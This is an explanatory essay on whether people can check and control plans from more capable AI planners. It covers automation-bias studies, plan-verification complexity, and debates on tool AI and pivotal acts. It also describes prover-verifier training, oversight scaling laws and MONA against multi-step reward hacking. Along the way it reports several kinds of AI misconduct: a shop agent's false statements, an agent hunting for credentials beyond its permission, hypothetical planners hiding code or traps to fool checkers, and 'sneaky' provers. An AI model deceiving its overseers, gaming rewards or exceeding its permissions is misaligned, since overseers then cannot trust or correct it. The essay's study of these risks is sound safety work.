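Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of businesses with human staff. Luna, an agent that runs mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It also had a company credit card, a phone number, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Andon Labs told the trade site blooloop that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. Luna also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

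Luna made mistakes with work schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* adds that Luna told a reporter the shop sold tea, which it doesn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a website for finding contractors.

These stories show that current agents can recruit people and direct their work. They can't show whether Luna is a good manager, because nobody ran a similar shop with the same budget and a human manager. They also can't show how much the staff contribute. If a worker notices that the rota leaves the shop empty on Saturday and comes in anyway, the accounts will record a normal Saturday. Measuring the staff's contribution would require a record of every instruction and what the staff did in response.

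The jobs are also unusually secure. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The workers can probably refuse an instruction from Luna with less risk than someone whose wages depend on an AI's assessment.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of people who work with AI in different roles, found that when an AI handed out assignments, workers said its output was presumed correct, and departing from it was hard. Workers had been able to ask a human manager questions and negotiate exceptions, but they had fewer of these conversations once the AI took over part of the manager's role. A planner might have learned from those conversations that a step was wrong.

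### The right to decide and the power to decide

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), they argue that real authority depends on who has the relevant information. A manager who knows little about a proposal may approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends, so the subordinate in effect decides, even though the manager keeps the right to say no. Giving subordinates more real authority encourages them to take the initiative, but the manager loses some control.

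The shop's owner may be in the same position as the manager, because the planner has read the whole codebase and the owner has read only a one-page plan. If the owner approves step 4 because the planner recommends it and nothing looks wrong, the planner has real authority over the dates, even if it has no access to the database. The planner also has real authority if an employee types in each command without understanding it. When a person executes the plan, people keep formal authority, but they have real authority only where they know enough to reach a different decision.

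Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. Suppose the planner asks the owner to approve 40 decisions on the night of the move. The owner has time to investigate eight and approves the rest. If two of the 40 are wrong, and the owner picks the eight at random, the chance of investigating neither mistake is

(32/40) × (31/39) ≈ 64%

and the chance of investigating both is under 4%. The owner has the right to refuse all 40 decisions but has real authority over at most eight. The odds improve if the owner spends the time on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the old database, and if the plan contains fewer decisions in the first place.

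Local knowledge can give real authority back to the person. All the Kenyan owners had the same right to ignore the adviser, but the more successful ones knew their customers better than it did and ignored much of its advice.

### Do people refuse bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an automated system's advice even when it is good. Giving people the right to refuse an AI's instructions is useful only if they refuse bad instructions much more often than good ones.

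Professionals tend to expect that they will judge an AI's advice for themselves. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most trainee family doctors in Germany said that the decision stays with them. One said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Three admitted that an AI's output had once come close to strongly influencing them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

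Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the score covers all six cases equally, and the errors affected only the three altered ones, the loss on those three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

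In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, Shaw and Nave gave some participants a chatbot that they could consult as often as they liked (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Without telling them, the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People working alone were right about 46% of the time, according to PsyPost. Accuracy rose to 71% with a chatbot that gave correct answers and fell to about 31% with one that gave wrong answers. When participants opened the chat, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time.

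So they rejected about 20% of the wrong answers and just under 10% of the right ones. Suppose the shop's employee refused instructions at those rates, and 5 of the planner's 100 instructions were wrong. The employee would refuse one of the five bad instructions and about nine of the 95 good ones, so four bad instructions would get through and most of the refusals would be mistaken. These rates may be too pessimistic, because moving a database is different from solving a puzzle, and these puzzles were of a kind that has a tempting wrong answer. But they show why counting refusals is a poor way to judge whether a person is in control.

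Paying people to be accurate helps a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* covers a second experiment, in which the researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy among people with the AI from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% for people without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work. In the shop's case, if continuing takes one click and stopping means writing a report, the employee will probably continue too often.

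Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. An employee who has watched an AI planner get the first six steps right may trust the seventh in a similar way.

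Many laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem, because participants have little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. The trial in Pakistan is a partial exception, since its doctors were diagnosing patients, though only on paper.

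Evidence from ordinary practice is also more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assessed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell from the doctors' notes which doctors had received its assessments, so the doctors were evidently not copying them wholesale. This is weaker evidence about whether doctors would reject bad advice, because nobody planted errors for them to catch.

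People can also refuse good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. In an experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the public to misjudge the advice, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

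The cadets may have done better because of their training, but they also differ from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't prove it. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the puzzle-solvers could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question. Committing first may make bad advice easier to notice, though neither experiment tested this. At step 4, the shop's employee could likewise decide how to read a sample of the ambiguous dates before looking at the planner's rule. If the rule gives different readings, the employee has a specific reason to stop and ask.

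## Whether an executor can check a plan it could not have written

An employee who compares their own reading of the dates with the planner's rule is checking the plan. Many proposals for using powerful AI safely depend on somebody doing this. The planner may be far more capable than anyone else involved, but a person or a trusted model reads its plan first and refuses anything dangerous. The argument needs three premises:

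1. Checking a plan is easier than making one.
2. The checker's picture of the world contains everything that matters to the result.
3. Nobody selected the plan for looking good to the checker.

All three hold for a sudoku puzzle. Filling in the grid may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. The rules are complete, and anyone who looks at every row, column and box will notice a wrong grid. A plan to move a shop's database is harder to judge, partly because some of what matters isn't written in the plan.

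### Finding a plan and checking one

For the simplest plans, there is a mathematical case that checking a plan is easier than writing one. In classical planning, every action has stated preconditions and effects. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. The known methods for solving them can take exponentially long.

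Checking a given sequence is much simpler. The checker goes through the actions in order, confirms that each one's preconditions hold, and compares the final facts with the goal. This takes time proportional to the length of the plan. Lin, Olz and colleagues note in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (2024) that existing software does this kind of checking.

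But a plan can be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 discs and over a billion for 30. A person checking one move per second would need 34 years to check the 30-disc solution.

If the plan has to be short, finding it becomes easier too. Lin and colleagues list finding a plan with a small number of steps as NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that solving them takes far longer than checking an answer. So the formal results are most useful to an executor whose plan is short enough to read.

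They also apply only to whether the plan works. Lin and colleagues show that checking whether a plan is the shortest possible is coNP-complete. This means that a single shorter plan would disprove the claim, but no quick general method is known for proving that none exists. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the cube, but showing that 19 moves wouldn't have been enough requires ruling out every shorter sequence. Similarly, the shop's employee may be able to confirm that a plan would move the data, but not that it is the safest way to do so.

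### Jobs within jobs, and plans with branches

An owner usually asks for a job to be done and leaves the individual commands to the planner. Researchers represent this with hierarchical planning, in which a library of methods breaks large tasks into smaller ones. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) gives the example of a journey that begins with leaving the house, by either the stairs or the lift. A checker then has to decide whether a sequence of actions would run and whether it is a permitted way to carry out the task.

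Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that verifying a hierarchical task network (HTN) plan is NP-complete, even if the checker already has the actions in an order that works. The hard part is working out which task each action belongs to, because one action might serve any of several tasks and each guess limits the others. The paper shows that the check can be as hard as vertex cover, the problem of choosing a limited number of points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them.

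To catch an unauthorised action, the executor has to know what each step is for. Suppose the owner asks the planner to move the database, archive the 2019 orders and remove old staff accounts, and gets back 200 commands, one of which deletes a table. That command would run without an error, but the executor has to know whether it is part of the archiving, part of removing the staff accounts, or something the owner didn't request.

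The planner can make this check easy. If every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, a computer can check the plan quickly, much as it would check a sentence against a grammar. Otherwise, the planner can send a full record of its work, including the method it used for each task and the task each command serves. The checker doesn't have to trust this record, because it can check that everything in it fits together. But the record needs to be complete. Behnke and colleagues found that checking a plan can still be NP-complete even when the checker has some information about how the planner broke down the tasks.

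More flexible plans are harder to check. Lin and colleagues prove that checking is PSPACE-hard when methods contain variables, which let one rule cover archiving the orders of any year. Behnke and colleagues cite a result on plans that contain instructions such as "if" and "while". Without loops, checking these plans is thought to be harder than any problem in NP, and with loops it can require memory that grows exponentially. A conditional plan tells the executor what to do when a step goes wrong, but it also gives the checker more cases to consider. The shop's planner could limit the cases by sending most unexpected results to the same safe branch, such as leaving the shop on the old server and reporting the problem.

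### A weak verifier and a strong prover

A checker can do more if it can question the planner instead of working from the plan alone. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) showed in *Delegating Computation* how a weak computer, the verifier, can check a long calculation by a much stronger one, the prover, without repeating it.

Their method builds on an older technique for checking a large sum. Suppose g is a polynomial with 30 inputs, and the prover claims that its values add up to S when each input is either 0 or 1. There are 2^30 combinations, over a billion, so the verifier can't add them up itself. Instead, it does the following:

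1. It asks the prover to add up the values over every input except the first. The answer is a polynomial h(x), where x is the first input.
2. It checks that h(0) + h(1) = S. If S is wrong, the true h would fail this test, so a cheating prover has to send a false one.
3. It picks a random number r and asks the prover to justify the value h(r). Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false h almost certainly has the wrong value at r.
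4. The claim about h(r) is a sum of the same kind with one input fewer. The verifier repeats the process until no inputs are left, then calculates one value of g for itself.

This takes 30 rounds instead of a billion additions. If each polynomial has degree 2 and the verifier picks from a billion numbers, the verifier accepts a cheating prover's false sum at most 30 × 2 times in a billion.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to whole computations. They arrange the computation in layers, with the input at the bottom and the result at the top. The verifier reduces a claim about the top layer to a claim about the layer below, and continues down until it reaches the input, which it already has. The method suits computations that can be split among many processors, because these need few layers. The verifier's work then grows roughly in proportion to the input size.

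For this kind of problem, the guarantee holds however clever the prover is and whatever it is trying to achieve. It holds even if the prover or someone else searched for the most convincing false answer, because they couldn't know in advance which random numbers the verifier would pick.

However, the method can check only a formally stated claim, such as "this program, run on this input, gives this output". The shop's planner could prove that running a conversion program on the old database produces the new one. It couldn't prove in this way that the program reads 03/04/2021 as the customer meant it, or that nobody will miss the old database. Someone would first have to write a program that defines the right answer and supply an input that describes the world correctly. This problem did not arise for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians already agreed on what the theorem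 says.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

People first argued at length in 2012 about whether a human reader could make a powerful planner safe. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and criticised its work on AI risk. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

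Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. He considers it far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, but he can look at its suggestion and ask for a different one. A tool works out which action would score highest and presents its reasoning in a form the user can follow, including the likely intermediate results and the other good options, whereas an agent works out the action and carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, so they can build powerful AI that works out actions without carrying them out. Such an AI might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

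If Karnofsky is right about how such a system would work, it would not select plans for how good they look to the user. The tool scores routes by time and distance, and the user's reaction doesn't affect the score.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that "present the reasoning in a form the user can follow" is much harder to program than it sounds. The system has to choose between possible explanations, so it needs some measure of a good one. One possible measure is how accurate the user's expectations are after reading the explanation. In an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The reply gave the patient an accurate expectation and met the request, because the disease is gone at no cost. If the measure is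 instead how good the outcome is, the system may score best by telling the user something false that leads them to take the action it rates highest.

He also doubted that people could follow an honest explanation. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence because it would produce a protein that cures cancer, people couldn't confirm that the protein would fold into the right shape. AI has since made it routine to predict protein shapes, so a scientist could now check the shape with a second program, but would still need experiments to find out whether the protein cures cancer.

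A planner could pick the fastest route and then draw it on a map, which is close to what Karnofsky calls a tool. It could also pick whichever plan and explanation will have the best effect on the reader, in which case it is already acting on the world through the reader. Language models that write a plan and stop look like tools, but developers train them partly on people's approval, so how an answer looks to its reader has influenced what they write.

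Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic, and can make it worse for everyone. Each driver can check that their own route looks sensible, but can't see what happens when thousands of others get similar advice.

### Is any decisive plan checkable?

Ten years later, Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about plans powerful enough to end the danger from AI. He calls carrying out such a plan a pivotal act. His argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an updated version of an essay from 2022, runs roughly as follows:

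1. If people could already carry out a pivotal act without AI's help, they could simply do it.
2. A plan they couldn't have made must depend on something that the AI has worked out about the world and they haven't.
3. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do.
4. If they could foresee every effect of an AI's plans, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

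He concludes that people could not check any plan of this kind and then safely use it. He gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the full design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody knew at the time.

This argument is about what the checker understands of the world, and it applies however well the checker follows steps. A thirteenth-century engineer could confirm that every pipe matched the drawing without learning what the machine was for. Similarly, if nobody has told the shop's employee about the accounts software, the employee could check every step of a plan without realizing that it deletes a database the software still reads.

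The argument is weaker where it moves from "people don't know this yet" to "people can't check it", because the planner can explain what it has discovered. Mathematicians can often follow a written proof they could never have found, learning the missing ideas as they go. A checker also doesn't need to foresee every effect, as long as it can rule out the harmful ones.

People can also test what they don't understand. Someone in the thirteenth century could switch on an air conditioner and feel that the air was cold. But a test reveals only what the tester thinks to measure. Some refrigerants in twentieth-century air conditioners damaged the ozone layer, which no test in a single room would have revealed. If people can carry out a plan only once and on a large scale, there may be no adequate test.

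Yudkowsky's case is strongest when the planner wants to mislead. In another of his examples, one AI designs a system of tiny machines and a second AI checks the design. The designer hides code in it for a new AI that will visibly share control of the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker finds the code and approves the design because of it. A human checker probably wouldn't find the code.

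### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Christiano (2022) wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When a reader asked for examples in the discussion that followed, he replied that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. He added that confirming that general relativity explains what astronomers observe is far easier than inventing the theory, and that anyone who can run programs on a new computer chip can find out whether it works without knowing how to build one.

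Christiano also rejects the idea that safety depends on one pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research or convincing demonstrations of the risk. He expects early powerful systems to carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks that give quick feedback. If he is right, a checker would usually check a series of smaller pieces, testing many of them before the next one begins, rather than have to accept or refuse one enormous plan. He adds that his hopes for safe AI don't rest mainly on verification being easy.

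In most of the examples, the checker can do more than read the work. It can run the chip, compare the theory with observations, or ask the programmer for tests and an explanation. The shop's employee could likewise test the plan on a copy of the database. That would show whether a conversion crashes, but not how a customer would react to a missing order.

Wentworth disagrees with Christiano that checking solutions is generally easy, and says in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that his view of AI would otherwise look much like Christiano's. He has argued that the hardest part of many fields is knowing which questions to ask, which non-experts don't know. A shopkeeper who hires a programmer can see that the website works, but may not think to ask whether another programmer could maintain it. Wentworth also gives the example of air conditioners, which he says people buy without noticing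 their flaws. A commenter on the post replied that, in their own experience, learning more about popular products mostly revealed good features they had missed.

Another commenter argued that computer scientists expect checking to be easier than solving because they generalize too much from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. Results on planning support this argument. It is easy to check a short classical plan but not to prove that it is the best one, and "choose a safe plan for this business" isn't a formal problem of either kind.

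Experts can also miss subtle errors for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Kempe's error was an honest mistake, but several people in the discussion of Christiano's post expected checking to become much harder, perhaps harder than doing the work, when someone is trying to fool the checker.

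Christiano replied that designing a chip that experts wrongly believe to be useful is probably harder than designing a useful one. If someone else points out the flaw, judging that objection is easier than building the deceptive chip. The checker therefore doesn't have to find every problem alone. The shop's owner could ask a second model to look for reasons to refuse the plan. If it reported that the accounts software still reads the old database, the employee could confirm this in a minute by looking at the list of connected programs. A second model helps when the checker lacks relevant knowledge, provided that the model has that knowledge and isn't cooperating with the planner.

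### When the planner can choose what the checker sees

Suppose a checker catches 90% of bad plans. This is good protection against a planner that makes occasional honest mistakes. But a planner that could write n bad plans and predict the checker's response to each could submit any that would pass. If the checker's errors on different plans are independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9^n.

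| Bad plans the planner considers | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |

If its errors are independent, even the checker that catches 99% of bad plans is more likely than not to approve one from this planner within 100 drafts. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. More drafts won't help the planner get a certain kind of harm past a checker that always recognises it, but a planner that finds a blind spot in the checker can use it every time.

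A planner can get a flawed plan past the executor without intending any harm. If it writes 50 honest drafts and submits the one the executor will like best, it will favour plans whose flaws the executor can't see over plans whose flaws are obvious. The executor's error rate on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on plans chosen to win its approval.

### Advice from an adviser who may be lying

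Miller and colleagues proposed using chess advisers to test whether a weak human player can do better by judging each suggestion than by ignoring them all. The player doesn't know whether the adviser is friendly or hostile, but the chance of a hostile one is high enough that always obeying would be worse than always ignoring the advice.

An adviser that wants the player to lose can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later, so it needs to understand how people see the board as well as how to play chess. A friendly adviser's strongest move may look strange to a person, so it may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can recognise as good. It also can't prove its honesty by what it says, because a hostile adviser could say the same things.

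Miller and colleagues suggest several ways to measure whether advice helps:

- The player picks a move before hearing any advice, and can then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser recommended. This reveals how often the advice changes the player's mind.
- The experimenters ignore games in which the player is nearly lost, because such a player has little to lose by following anyone.
- They vary the chance that the adviser is friendly. If players can make use of an adviser that is friendly only 20% of the time, that would be better news for people who hope to use powerful AI than if they needed 40%.

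Their paper is a proposal and reports no games that were actually played. It includes a simple game with doors that shows when a good record is evidence of good intentions. A player has to open two of many doors. One hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest are empty. Before each choice, an adviser who knows what is behind every door recommends one. A friendly adviser recommends the great prize first, but a hostile one never would, because the player would gain more from that prize than any later trick could make them lose. So if the player finds the great prize behind the first door, they can trust the second recommendation.

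A variant of the game adds a trap behind another door. The trap goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. The hostile adviser will now direct the player to the great prize first, to win the player's trust. Both advisers begin in the same way, so the player cannot tell from the first recommendation whether the adviser is hostile.

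Suppose the small prize is worth 10, the trap costs 1,000, and q is the chance that the adviser is friendly. Following the second recommendation is worth 10q − 1,000(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 99%. Below that, the player should pick one of the many other doors at random, because it will almost certainly be empty.

The shop's plan is structured like the game with the trap. The early steps are easy to reverse, and the last one deletes the old database. Six correct steps are good evidence of the planner's competence but poor evidence of its aims, because a planner aiming to destroy the data would also get the first six steps right. If the owner first makes a backup that the planner can't reach, the trap would do much less damage and the owner wouldn't need to trust the planner as much.

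Miller and colleagues also describe a version without an opponent, in which the player chooses inputs for a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the player can easily calculate the output, a hostile adviser can only waste a little of the player's time. If the player can calculate the output only for some inputs, a friendly adviser should look for the best answer among those inputs. A planner that can identify which plans its executor can check could likewise choose only among those, with some loss of quality.

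### How oversight changes with the capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how quickly oversight weakens as the overseen model becomes more capable. It treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. The study used four games: Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies; a debate; a search for malicious code that a model has hidden in a program; and a war game. It measured how models of different abilities performed on each side and described the results with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

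From these ratings, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the model being overseen were 400 Elo points more capable in general. The estimates allow for chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for malicious code and 9.4% in the war game. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

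A chess player rated 400 points below their opponent scores about 9% on average. In three of the four games, the overseer's chances are not much better than those of such a player in a direct contest. This counts against the premise that checking a plan is easier than writing one, at least when the stronger side is trying to win. Debate, the fourth game, is different because two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, so one of them points out the flaws in the wrong answer. But a judge who is right 51.7% of the time would be too unreliable to protect a customer database.

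The games exaggerate the difficulty of supervising an ordinary planner, which usually isn't trying to defeat its overseer. They also leave out many of the aids the shop has, such as a copy of the database to practise on. But a cheap executor may be more than 400 points behind its planner.

### Training strong models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also narrow the gap by training the planner to write work that a weaker reader can check, a property that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility. They tried this with school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*.

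In one experiment, training a strong model only to get the right answers helped it solve more problems but made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging those of a less heavily trained model.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained a strong model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in runs where its role was "helpful" and with wrong ones in runs where its role was "sneaky". The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Over several rounds, the sneaky solutions became subtler, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier to check.

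As training went on, people who took no part in it also became more accurate at judging the helpful solver's work, but less accurate at judging the sneaky solver's. The same method can therefore produce a planner that is better at deceiving people, so a developer who uses it has to be sure which solver ends up in the product.

Training for solutions that were both correct and checkable improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The loss may be acceptable when the executor is weaker than the planner, because a better plan is of little use if the executor has to take it on trust.

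Arithmetic problems are a favourable case for this training. Each has one known answer, which made it possible to reward the helpful solver only when it was right. Each problem also contains all the information the verifier needs. There is no known right answer to whether a shop should delete its old database on Sunday night, and a clearly written plan can still leave out the accounts software that still uses it.

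### Will people keep the checker?

Even a checker that works is useful only while people are willing to wait for it. Gwern argues that competition will lead to the removal of human checkers. One reason is Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only one part. If a person's approval takes half the time in a trading system, infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed, so a rival that removes the person can go much faster.

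The same thing happens more slowly in other work. Suppose a job takes the planner and the executor nine hours and the owner spends one hour checking, so the check is 10% of the total time. If the models become ten times as fast, their work takes 54 minutes, and the check takes up more than half of the total. The owner then has a much stronger reason to skip the check, even though it still takes only an hour.

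Gwern adds that a person's contribution can become harmful as the AI improves. His example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, the best teams let several engines suggest moves and chose between them. From about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

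He also thinks that systems that can act will become more intelligent than those that only advise, because they can choose what data to collect, run experiments and decide how long to think. An agent can always behave like a tool by only giving advice, so in his view it should never do worse than a tool.

Karnofsky considered an argument of this kind in 2012. He accepted that someone might release an agent to gain power over rivals, but thought that such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and wouldn't use safety research either. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His response fits the case of a reckless developer better than that of a shop owner who skips a one-hour check because competitors skip it.

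Gwern's argument concerns what people will choose and doesn't settle whether their checks would have worked. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change. The pressure to skip checks also differs between tasks. A trader who waits a second loses the trade, whereas a shop moves its database perhaps once in several years, and an hour's delay does little harm. The shop's owner can also let the routine steps run unchecked and spend that hour checking the switch to the new database and the deletion of the old one.

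## Limiting a planner whose aims or judgement are in doubt

Spending an hour checking the switch and the deletion protects the shop only if the owner can recognise a bad step. The owner may also want a planner that is less likely to write bad steps, or that can do less damage when it writes one. Developers can shape a planner's aims through training, and the owner can restrict what it may do while it runs. How much either measure helps depends on what is wrong with the planner.

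### Mistakes, overstepping and other aims

Suppose the old server also holds a database that belongs to the accounts software, and the planner has the executor delete it. The planner may have mistakenly thought that nothing used the database. It may have knowingly overstepped by tidying the server when the owner had asked only for a move. Or it may have an aim of its own, such as causing a fault that only it can repair, so that the owner has to call it back.

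Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) separates the same causes and gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One agent, told to cancel "my job", seems to have misjudged the target when it chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Another went beyond what its user had allowed when it hit a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. Anthropic also lists a cause outside the model, text from a stranger that redirects the agent.

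Better information would prevent the mistake about the accounts database. Overstepping calls for clear limits on the job instead, but a planner with its own aims could understand those limits and ignore them. The owner can't tell from a single deletion which kind of planner they have. A server account without permission to delete anything would block the deletion in all three cases, but it would also block step 7 of the shop's plan, a deletion the owner wants.

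### Training on approval, one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most reward. If the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, the model may find ways to score highly that they would reject. Researchers call this reward hacking. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind, addresses hacks that take several steps, with early actions setting up a later payoff. These are hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

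At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to choose the action that leads to the highest total

r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

where r_i is the reward for the current step and T is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) An early action therefore gets credit for everything it makes possible later. This is how a model can learn long plans that nobody taught it, including plans that nobody wanted.

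MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes how early actions get credit:

1. The model takes one step.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to.
3. The training software adds this estimate, the approval A_i, to the step's immediate reward.
4. Training adjusts the model to raise r_i + A_i for that step alone. Rewards from later steps have no influence on it.

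The model can still learn to follow a long plan, but each step has to look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

Imagine that a developer trains the shop's planner on practice moves. The planner first writes the check that the new database must pass. It then converts the dates and earns a reward for each record that passes. These invented numbers compare two checks:

| Check | Approval for the check | Later reward for the conversion | Total in ordinary training | Total for this step in MONA |
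|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rows | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Count the rows and test a sample of dates | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training rewards the planner more for choosing the row count, because even a careless conversion will pass it. MONA rewards the stricter check more, because only the overseer's rating counts at this point and the overseer thinks that check is slightly more useful. If the overseer saw no difference and gave both checks 0.8, the planner would have no reason under MONA to prefer either, but ordinary training would still favour the row count by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA therefore removes the reward for the trick even if the overseer never notices it.

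Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with causal diagrams. In ordinary training, a path runs from the current action through every later state to every later reward, so the model has an incentive to influence all of them. In MONA, the path ends at the current state and the current scores. The model still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current step, but none to prepare a later step that will fool the overseer or to leave work that only it can finish.

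How well MONA works for a planner depends on how much the planner writes at once. If it writes all seven steps of the shop's plan in one document, the whole document counts as a single step, and MONA doesn't stop the planner from hiding a trick across different parts of it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. For the shop, that would mean training the planner to propose the backup, then the copy, then the conversion, with a separate approval for each. This still leaves open whether those approvals can be well informed.

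### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments that they built to make reward hacking easy to observe. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

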